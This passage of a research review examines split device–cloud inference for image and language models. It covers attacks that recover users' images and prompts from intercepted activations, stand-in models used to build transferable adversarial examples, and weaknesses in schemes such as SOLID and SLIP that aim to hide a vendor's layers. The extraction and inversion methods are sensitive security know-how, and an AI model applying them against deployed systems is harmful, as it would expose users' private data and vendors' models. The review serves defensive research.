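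The attacker generates the training images for this from the client part itself, whose weights contain some information about the data it was trained on. Its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features, store the mean and variance of each feature during training. The attacker generates 10,000 synthetic images whose features have similar means and variances.

The attack recovered recognisable photographs from ResNet-50, a standard image network, after 42 convolutional layers. On RepVGG-A0, a network with 22 convolution blocks, the recovered images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.83 decibels, compared with 10.90 for the search by He and colleagues. The attack took about 0.015 seconds for four images, while the search took 210 seconds. Both networks were off-the-shelf pretrained models.

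For language models, *What Does the Server See?* introduces ActInv, which searches for the user's prompt. The device holds the embedding table and the first five transformer blocks. The server starts with random embeddings, adjusts them jointly until those blocks produce the observed activations, and then replaces each with the nearest token embedding.

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 99.91% of the tokens in the recovered prompts were correct, and the recovered prompts covered 99.31% of the original tokens. The lowest coverage for any model was about 92%. The paper tests only Qwen3 and Falcon models, whose weights anyone can download, and gives the server full access to those weights.

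The paper explains ActInv's success with a proof by other researchers that language models almost surely turn different prompts into different activations. That proof doesn't quite cover the attack, because ActInv searches over arbitrary vectors, and two different vectors could produce the same activations even if no two prompts do. The proof also doesn't cover secret layers. A server that knows the weights can check whether a prompt produces the observed activations, but if the weights are secret, a wrong prompt and wrong weights may together produce the same activations. For example, if the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the stand-in, and the two words are swapped in every prompt, all the activations stay the same.

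These results show what a user loses if the layers are public, as they normally are for a product built on an open model. None of them is evidence that a server can recover hidden layers, because the server already had the layers.

### Servers that can use the device

A server's operator can often overcome the secrecy of the client's layers by becoming a customer. If every device runs the same client part, the operator can feed images of its choice to one device and observe the activations that reach the server. The resulting pairs of inputs and activations remove the ambiguity between inputs and weights.

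He and colleagues used such pairs in two ways. The simpler one trains a decoder to turn activations back into images, without recovering the layers. After four convolutions on CIFAR-10, the similarity between the reconstructed and original images was 0.694 when the decoder was trained on the same images as the client part, and 0.680 when it was trained on other images from the same dataset. It fell to 0.293 when the decoder was trained on random noise, so the attacker needs some idea of what real inputs look like.

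The other method uses the pairs to train a stand-in for the client part, then runs the image search on the stand-in. This worked almost as well as knowing the weights. After four convolutions on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.689, compared with 0.694 for the true layers. After one convolution, it was 0.977, compared with 0.996, although the squared error was about eight times as high.

He et al. treat this stand-in as an indirect way to recover images, because the decoder usually gave better ones. But it is their most important result for the secrecy of the layers. A stand-in that supports the search this well must respond to changes in an image much as the real layers do. They didn't measure its accuracy when connected to the server part, but it would probably have been high.

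### A listener who copies both halves

An outsider without access to either half can use the same kind of pairs. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, consider an attacker who intercepts the activations between device and cloud. The attacker wants to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients can create these changes using a stand-in network. The changes "transfer" if they also fool the target.

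The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker runs images through the target and records the activations. These arrive as one long list of numbers, so the attacker looks for repeating patterns in how the numbers vary together, which reveal the width of the original grid. In the digit classifier from earlier, finding a width of 14 in a list of 1,568 numbers would imply a 14 × 14 grid with 1,568 / 196 = 8 filters.
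2. It takes a standard network, picks a place to cut it, and inserts a few layers that convert the activations there to the intercepted shape.
3. It trains this stand-in to reproduce both the activations and the target's answers, with equal weight on each. If it can't see the answers, it uses the images' true labels.
4. It creates adversarial examples on the stand-in and tries them on the target.

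With 512 activations, the width estimate was right in every case shown. For the main tests, the attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the target hadn't trained on. The targets were three standard networks with published weights, but the attacker didn't use those weights and trained its own VGG16 from scratch, so the tests do concern layers that the attacker doesn't know.

In one CIFAR-10 test, with no pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, 96% of the adversarial examples transferred. Without the activations, 61% did. The table gives the transfer rates for the same limit on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, with the target and the stand-in cut after the same block:

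| Target | Without activations | Cut after block 1 | Cut after block 2 | Cut after block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

Another set of tests used attacks that also query the target up to 100 times per image. Against a ResNet on CIFAR-10, one such attack succeeded 69.6% of the time with a stand-in trained on the target's full output probabilities, and 95.7% of the time with a stand-in trained on activations and true labels but not the target's predictions. The published rates for these tests all match fractions with a denominator of 92 or 93, so each was probably measured on fewer than 100 images, but a 26-point gap is still far too large to be chance.

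The attacker in Rossolini and colleagues' experiments chooses the images and knows which activation came from which image, though they describe their assumptions as mild. A user of the service could do this, as they note. Someone who only intercepts activations from strangers' photographs wouldn't have these pairs of images and activations, and so couldn't train the stand-in this way.

When Rossolini and colleagues varied the weight on matching the activations, the stand-in's accuracy on unaltered images barely improved, while the transfer rate rose clearly. Networks can use many different features to classify a photograph correctly, but an adversarial example exploits the particular features that a network uses. Matching the activations therefore seems to make the stand-in more like the target in ways that an accuracy test doesn't detect.

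That would be very useful to an attacker who wants to fool the original network, but of little use to a thief who wants to sell predictions. It is unclear how faithful the copy is, because adversarial examples also transfer between networks that share only their training task, as the rates without activations show. Rossolini and colleagues don't report how often the copy and the original give the same answer.

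### Servers with only their own half

If the server can't query a device, it can still train a stand-in for the device's layers through its own layers. He et al. did this in 2019, four years before PCAT, using the same method as PCAT's basic version. They then ran their image search on the stand-in.

The table compares this stand-in with the true layers and with the stand-in trained on queries. All values are structural similarities from the same image search.

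| Dataset, convolutions on the device | True layers | Stand-in from queries | Stand-in through server part: same architecture, original training images | Stand-in through server part: different architecture and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.695 |
| MNIST, 2 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.498 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
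| CIFAR-10, 6 | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.079 |

In the row for four convolutions, the stand-in trained on queries matched the true layers, but the one trained through the server part was useless for recovering images, even with the right architecture and the original training images. It may still have been a good functional copy, like PCAT's against a client part with as many convolutions, and failed because the image search also depends on feature directions that the server part ignores. This explanation is likely but not demonstrated, since He and colleagues don't report their stand-in's accuracy.

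The last row says almost nothing about stand-ins, because the search failed even with the true layers.

Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. On MNIST with one convolution, a server with the right architecture but different images reached 0.912, well above the 0.742 with the original training images. There is no obvious reason why different images should help, so results probably varied a lot from run to run.

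He et al. conclude that inputs are much harder to recover when the attacker cannot query the device's layers, and they advise model owners to restrict access to those layers. Their results support this for the user's images. Restricting queries would also stop the server from closely imitating the layers, but it probably would not stop the server from building a working copy, at least when the server has labelled examples of the task.

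### What a deeper cut protects

He and colleagues also recommend giving the device more layers, ideally including a fully connected one. When they tried every cut in a small MNIST network, the images recovered without queries got much worse at the first fully connected layer. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, while a fully connected layer mixes all of them and usually outputs far fewer numbers than it receives.

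Depth alone is less reliable protection. Dong and colleagues found that images recovered from RepVGG-A0 were about equally good anywhere between the 8th and 16th blocks. Quality dropped noticeably at the second convolution, which shrinks the activation from 602,112 numbers to 150,528. The 224 × 224 colour image contains exactly that many numbers, so the activation still had room for the whole image. Only the last two layers removed most of the detail, and after the final layer just the main colour was visible.

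For language models, the paper on ActInv varied the number of blocks on the device from two to seven, using the smallest Qwen3 model. To make the differences visible, the device set half of each activation's numbers to zero. As the number of blocks rose, the share of the prompt's tokens that the server recovered fell from 98.89% to 69.82% on general questions. On medical questions, it fell from 99.60% to 75.81%, which is usually still enough to understand the patient's question.

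These results all measure the user's privacy against a server that knows the layers or has built a stand-in for them. A deeper cut can expose other secrets more. In the SVHN tests by Rossolini and colleagues, intercepted activations were usually more useful to the attacker when they came from a later block, presumably because later features are closer to the decision. The attacker has to cut its stand-in at a similar depth, though. Training on activations made the attack worse than not using them when the target's cut was deep and the stand-in's was very shallow. But the attacker can record the activations once, train several stand-ins with different cuts and keep the most accurate one, which also tended to transfer best.

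A vendor that wants to protect the layers on the server has even more reason to avoid splitting the network at a late layer. Putting a fully connected layer on the device normally means putting every convolutional layer there too. In tests by Li, Rakin and colleagues, a client that held that much of a VGG-11 could replace the remaining layers with no loss of accuracy.

### Layers fine-tuned in private

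None of the four studies measures how well a server could recover layers that a client has privately adapted from a public model. For example, a hospital might adapt the first blocks of an open language model to its own records and rent a server to run the rest. The server would have the public weights but not the hospital's changes. The language-model results assume the exact weights are known, and the image experiments with unknown layers don't start from a public model.

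The server's operator couldn't buy a device containing such layers, as it could with a mass-market product, so it couldn't run the attack with chosen queries unless someone at the hospital cooperated.

Inference may be easier to attack than fine-tuning in other ways. Yao and Li's search for the client's text failed after one training update largely because of dropout, which is normally switched off after training. Longer fine-tuning would move the weights further from the public ones and should weaken the search, but it isn't clear how quickly.

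The server also knows some of the client's inputs. *What Does the Server See?* describes a split in which the server chooses each new token of the answer, and the device runs that token through its own layers to produce the next activation. In a long answer, the server therefore knows the input token for most of the activations it receives. These activations also depend on the prompt, because transformer layers use earlier tokens when they process each new one. Even so, a server could start from the public weights and adjust them until they reproduce the activations of the tokens it chose. None of the studies covered here tests this. If the device also kept the last layers, it could choose the tokens itself, and the server would no longer know them.

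A useful experiment would connect the recovered layers to the server's part of the model and compare their accuracy with that of the original public layers in the same position. If the public layers work nearly as well as the hospital's private ones, high accuracy from the recovered layers is weak evidence that the attack worked, and the hospital has little to lose from it. If the public layers work badly, the recovered layers' improvement over them would measure how much of the private fine-tuning the server had recovered.

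## Proposed and deployed partitions meant to keep layers secret

Many device–cloud splits hide the vendor's layers only as a side effect. *PrivTune* (2025), for example, puts a language model's embedding layers on the device and keeps the rest in the cloud. The vendor doesn't have to hand over the full model, but the purpose of the split is to protect the user's text during fine-tuning. Three other proposals choose the split to keep weights secret, and each includes a test of whether someone who holds the visible part can restore the rest.

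### Hiding the first layers or the last

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme called SOLID for customers who want to run and adapt a language model on their own premises. The vendor hands over most of the model but hides a few layers in a secure environment. SOLID hides the first one or two transformer layers, whereas an earlier design hid the last layer.

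The attacker is the customer. In the main attack, it fills the hidden positions with random weights and fine-tunes the result on about 51,000 samples, drawn equally from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and Alpaca (instructions with answers). Huang and colleagues score the copy on sixteen benchmarks, divide each score by the original's and average the ratios:

| Model | Last layer hidden | First one or two layers hidden (SOLID) | All but the first six layers hidden | Everything hidden |
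|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% |

The last column shows the own-data baseline, in which the attacker trains a whole network from random weights on the same samples. Relative to this baseline, the attack closed 66% to 86% of the gap when the last layer was hidden and at most 2% when the first layers were hidden.

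A ratio of 22% amounts to guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% of them right. The Llama2-70B baseline scored 36.5% of what the original model did, which is about what guessing would achieve. On code, maths and open questions, the baseline and the SOLID copies scored almost zero.

The last-layer design failed, which is consistent with the image experiments, where a client that held every convolution could replace the remaining layers without loss. On MMLU, the copy of Llama2-7B scored 110% as high as the original, probably because the attacker had trained on MMLU questions.

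The fourth column is close to an ordinary device–cloud split. The customer holds the first six layers, and the vendor holds the rest and adds noise to the model's outputs. Access to the first six layers did not measurably help this attacker.

The position of the hidden layers matters more in some models than in others. With one layer hidden in Llama2-7B, the copy stayed near 20% as long as that layer came before about the fourteenth. With two layers hidden in Phi-2, only hiding the very first ones worked, so a vendor can't assume that a safe position in one model is safe in another. The amount hidden also matters. When Huang and colleagues hid only one small matrix in the first layer of Llama2-7B, the copy reached 85%, compared with 22% when they hid the whole layer.

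Hiding layers makes the model less flexible, since the customer can't adapt layers it doesn't have. As the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B rose from one to five, accuracy after adapting the model to maths fell from 29% to 21%.

SOLID's result is hard to reconcile with PCAT, in which a server that also held the later layers trained a stand-in for the first ones and closed most of the gap. Size may be part of the explanation. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million parameters, while PCAT's largest gains came against client parts with roughly a few hundred thousand. But a copy that is still no better than guessing after 51,000 samples may also have failed because its training was too short or unstable, rather than because the visible layers contain too little information.

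The main attack on SOLID appears to learn only from text, but a customer could also attack it more directly. The customer's own layers process the hidden layers' output, so the customer can pair texts of its choice with the resulting activations and train a stand-in on the pairs. Each token supplies thousands of numbers to match. He et al. did this with small image networks and got a stand-in almost as useful as the real layers.

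If SOLID were used across a device–cloud cut, with the vendor's cloud running the hidden first layers, the customer would have to send its text to the cloud, which it wanted to avoid. So the vendor and the customer both have good reason to run the first layers themselves. Yao and Li explain that a privacy-minded client also needs the last layers, because in text generation the labels are the text itself, shifted by one word. The image experiments showed a similar conflict between hiding the server's layers and hiding the client's data.

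### Splitting matrices instead of layers

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from Microsoft, divides individual weight matrices, which avoids choosing between first and last layers. It assumes that the vendor wants cheap devices to do most of the computing and that the attacker has full control of the device.

SLIP uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices in order of size. The cloud keeps the largest few terms and the device gets the others. For a small matrix:

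[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The cloud would keep the first term and the device the second. (In practice the cloud must keep at least two terms, because Refael and colleagues show that an attacker can solve for a single missing one after a few queries.)

The part of the model left on the device works very badly by itself. Refael and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama2-7B, removing fewer than ten terms from certain kinds of matrix in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the start of the model, which is consistent with SOLID's choice of layers.

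The device and the cloud have to cooperate on every split matrix, and a device that sees enough of a matrix's inputs and outputs can solve a system of linear equations for its entries. To prevent this, the cloud adds a random mask r to the activation a before sending it. The device multiplies the sum by its part of the matrix, W_D, and the cloud subtracts the precomputed W_D r from the result.

If a = (1, 2) and r = (5, 3) in the example above, the device receives (6, 5) and returns (1, −1). The cloud subtracts (2, −2) and gets (−1, 1), which is W_D a. It then adds its own term's contribution, (6, 6), to get the full result, (5, 7). The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, so every masked value is equally likely and reveals nothing to the device about a.

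### What SLIP's proof leaves open

Refael and colleagues prove that a device learns nothing from the protocol that it couldn't learn by querying the complete model. The proof assumes that the partition is "safe", meaning that the device's part gives an attacker no real advantage over such queries. They present this assumption as a hypothesis about language models and support it with experiments, so the guarantee depends on that experimental evidence.

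The published protocol for feed-forward networks also seems to let the device see real input-output pairs of a split layer, which the masks were supposed to withhold. This happens when neither the layer before nor the layer after is split. The device computes the split layer's input itself, and the cloud sends it the unmasked output because the device has to compute the next layer. The proof replaces the masked messages with random ones and obtains the final answer from the complete model, but doesn't appear to account for the unmasked activations in between.

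If several split layers are consecutive, the masks hide the values between them, so the device sees only the group's inputs and outputs. Solving for the weights exactly would be much harder, but an attacker already has most of each matrix and could train a substitute model on these input-output pairs.

The theorem also applies only if the device follows the protocol, although the paper's attacker has taken over the device. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a formal companion paper, adds a definition of integrity against malicious parties.

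Refael and colleagues tested the division by fine-tuning the exposed part of Phi-2 on Alpaca for ten epochs. They used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and learns a correction to each matrix that is a sum of a few terms. LoRA suits this attack because the missing piece of each matrix has the same form, so LoRA could in principle restore it exactly. As a baseline, they also fine-tuned a Phi-2 with randomised weights. Restoration became easier as they exposed more of the model, but divisions that offloaded 92% to 97.5% of it resisted recovery.

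The delay figures come from a simulation of a simplified Llama2 with only feed-forward layers, a third of which were split. The device took 150 milliseconds, the cloud less than one, and data transfer 71, about a third of the total.

The cloud did only 1.5% of the operations, but this figure seems to exclude the preparation of masks. For each use of a split matrix, the cloud must multiply W_D by a new random vector, which takes as many multiplications as the device's own step. With a third of the layers split, the preparation would take roughly a third as much computation as a normal run of the model. SLIP lets the cloud do this work in advance, when it is idle, but doesn't remove the need for it.

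A vendor could reuse masks to save work, but this would weaken security. If the cloud sends a + r and later a′ + r, the device can subtract them and learn a − a′. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses of precomputed noise in related schemes, which rely on protected hardware instead of a cloud server.

### An attacker with a public base model

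The attackers in the SOLID and SLIP tests could use the visible part of the model, which makes these tests better than only checking that the visible part fails on its own. They started with random weights in the hidden positions, not weights from a public base model. Because the victims were public models themselves, this setup imitates a vendor that trained its model from scratch and published nothing.

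A customer trying to recover the hidden layers is much better equipped if the vendor adapted a public model, because the customer can start from the published weights, as the server did in Yao and Li's tests.

Against SOLID, the customer would put the public model's first layers in the hidden positions. If the vendor's fine-tuning changed those layers only slightly, the copy should work at once. The measure that SOLID uses to decide how many layers to hide can't detect this. It is the average loss with random weights in the hidden positions, before any fine-tuning:

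DD(I) = E[L(θ₀(I))]

Here I is the set of hidden layers, and θ₀(I) is the model with those layers randomised. SOLID hides layers, starting from the first, until the loss of θ₀(I) is within 5% of the loss of a completely random model. If the hidden layers were filled with public weights instead of random ones, the loss would probably start low no matter how many layers the vendor hid.

SLIP has the same weakness. Suppose the public matrix is [3 1; 1 3], as above, and fine-tuning turns it into [3.1 1; 1 3.1]. The device then holds [1.05 −1.05; −1.05 1.05]. The attacker computes the largest term of the public matrix, [2 2; 2 2], adds it to the device's matrix, and gets [3.05 0.95; 0.95 3.05]. Every entry is within 0.05 of the secret matrix, and the attacker gets this without querying the model. Fine-tuning that changed the largest terms a lot would be safer, but a vendor would have to check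 whether its own fine-tuning does so.

The choice of data also favours the defender. In both tests the attacker used general questions and instructions, and SOLID's benchmarks range from common sense to programming. An attacker who only wants a model for medical questions could train on labelled medical questions without restoring the model's other abilities. That should take less data than doing well on sixteen benchmarks, so a low average score doesn't rule it out.

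### Layers that keep changing

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) aims to hide layers from the people who run them. Many participants pool their machines to train and serve a language model, and each machine runs one stage, a block of consecutive layers. The participants hope to earn money by selling access, which only works if none of them can obtain the whole model. No participant holds every stage at once, but an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected them all.

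The remedy deliberately uses the ambiguity between weights and activations that hinders a passive server. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 2 and the next begins by multiplying by 3. The two participants pick a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6, and the product is still 6. At the next change they pick 4 and get 40 and 0.15. An attacker who took the first weight before this change and the second after it would get 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 instead of 6.

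The real scheme uses a random invertible matrix T. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the participants replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, then discard T. The participants in a change see T and could undo it if they moved straight to the neighbouring stage, so the protocol makes newcomers wait for two changes.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small language models at 32-bit precision, and perplexity moved by less than 0.01. They estimate that, with a change every 30 seconds, the scheme adds 3% to delay, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to graphics memory when the model is in use. One change takes about 0.05 seconds, under 0.2% of the 30-second interval, so the 3% presumably counts the step once per layer. Encrypted computation has far higher overhead. All the measurements come from simulations on a single machine.

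An attacker can still succeed by holding every stage within a short window. For transformer layers, the paper approximates the chance of this within n changes as

(n − 2)(3pR)^S,

where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. Take an attacker with 1% of the machines, and ten copies of each of ten stages. By this formula it could expect to succeed after about 170,000 changes, or two months at one every 30 seconds. With 20 stages, the wait would be about 27,000 years. Long and colleagues do say that the number of copies has to stay small, and the example shows how much depends on it.

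They also tested an attacker who stitches together layers from different times and fine-tunes the result. The stitched Llama 3.2 1B started with a perplexity above 60,000, no better than random weights. Bringing it down to 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. The own-data baseline here is measured in computing instead of accuracy, and the stolen layers saved at most 40% of it.

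This comparison is fair but limited in two ways. A perplexity of 20 is a modest target, probably much worse than the original Llama's, so the test doesn't show how much computing it would take to make a copy as good as the original. The test also appears to fine-tune the whole stitched model, although the attacker is missing essentially one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at each boundary, each with about 4 million of the model's more than a billion numbers. An attack that froze the stolen weights and trained only these matrices might need far less computing.

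The attacker can also calculate the missing matrix M directly if it sees the activations X and X′ that the same text produced at two different times, because X′ = XM. Long and colleagues consider identical inputs impractical to arrange and easy to prevent.

An attacker may not need identical inputs once the model has finished training. The paper's preferred matrices only rotate or reflect the activations. If people keep sending similar text, the activations at the two times have the same overall pattern apart from the rotation. With enough activations from each time, an attacker could find the directions in which each set varies most, pair these in order, and use averages to determine which way each one points. Many of the 2,048 directions would probably be too similar to pair reliably, so this is an idea to test, not a working attack. The attacks Long and colleagues describe rely on identical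 inputs or on fine-tuning.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody can obtain the weights, nobody can examine them for safety problems or seize them to disable a harmful model. They suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour.

### Surveys and experience in use

Surveys of split learning are little help in judging such schemes. The taxonomy by Shabbir and colleagues describes ten kinds of attack in four families. Four kinds reconstruct inputs, two infer labels, one infers other properties of the data, and two manipulate the model or its predictions. Only the tenth, functionality stealing, copies layers, and those layers are the client's. Shabbir and colleagues cite a single paper for it. None of the ten involves a client copying the server's layers, although Li, Rakin and colleagues had published five such attacks in 2023.

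The search method partly explains why layer theft makes up a small share of the taxonomy. The example search terms include "privacy attacks on split learning" and "inference attacks in split learning" but none about stolen models, and the search excluded papers that did not mention split learning explicitly. Refael and colleagues call their method hybrid inference and Huang and colleagues call theirs on-premises deployment, so such a search would probably miss both. The small share therefore reflects how researchers label their work more than how often such attacks would succeed.

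Working systems split large models across machines whose owners don't trust each other. Long and colleagues mention Petals, which lets participants run a language model together over the Internet and produces up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Petals shows that such a split is practical, but it is meant to pool computing power and has no mechanism to stop participants from extracting the model.

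A long record of use without a reported theft would be weak evidence that a partition is safe. A passive attacker sends nothing unusual, so the owner may not notice a theft. If the thief trains new layers to replace the hidden ones, the owner will find it hard to prove where the copy came from, and a company that could prove it might choose not to disclose the theft. If few companies rely on a partition to protect a valuable model, few thieves have had a reason to try. The record would be stronger evidence if a vendor had invited outsiders to attack its partition, given them the public base model and some task data, and published the results.
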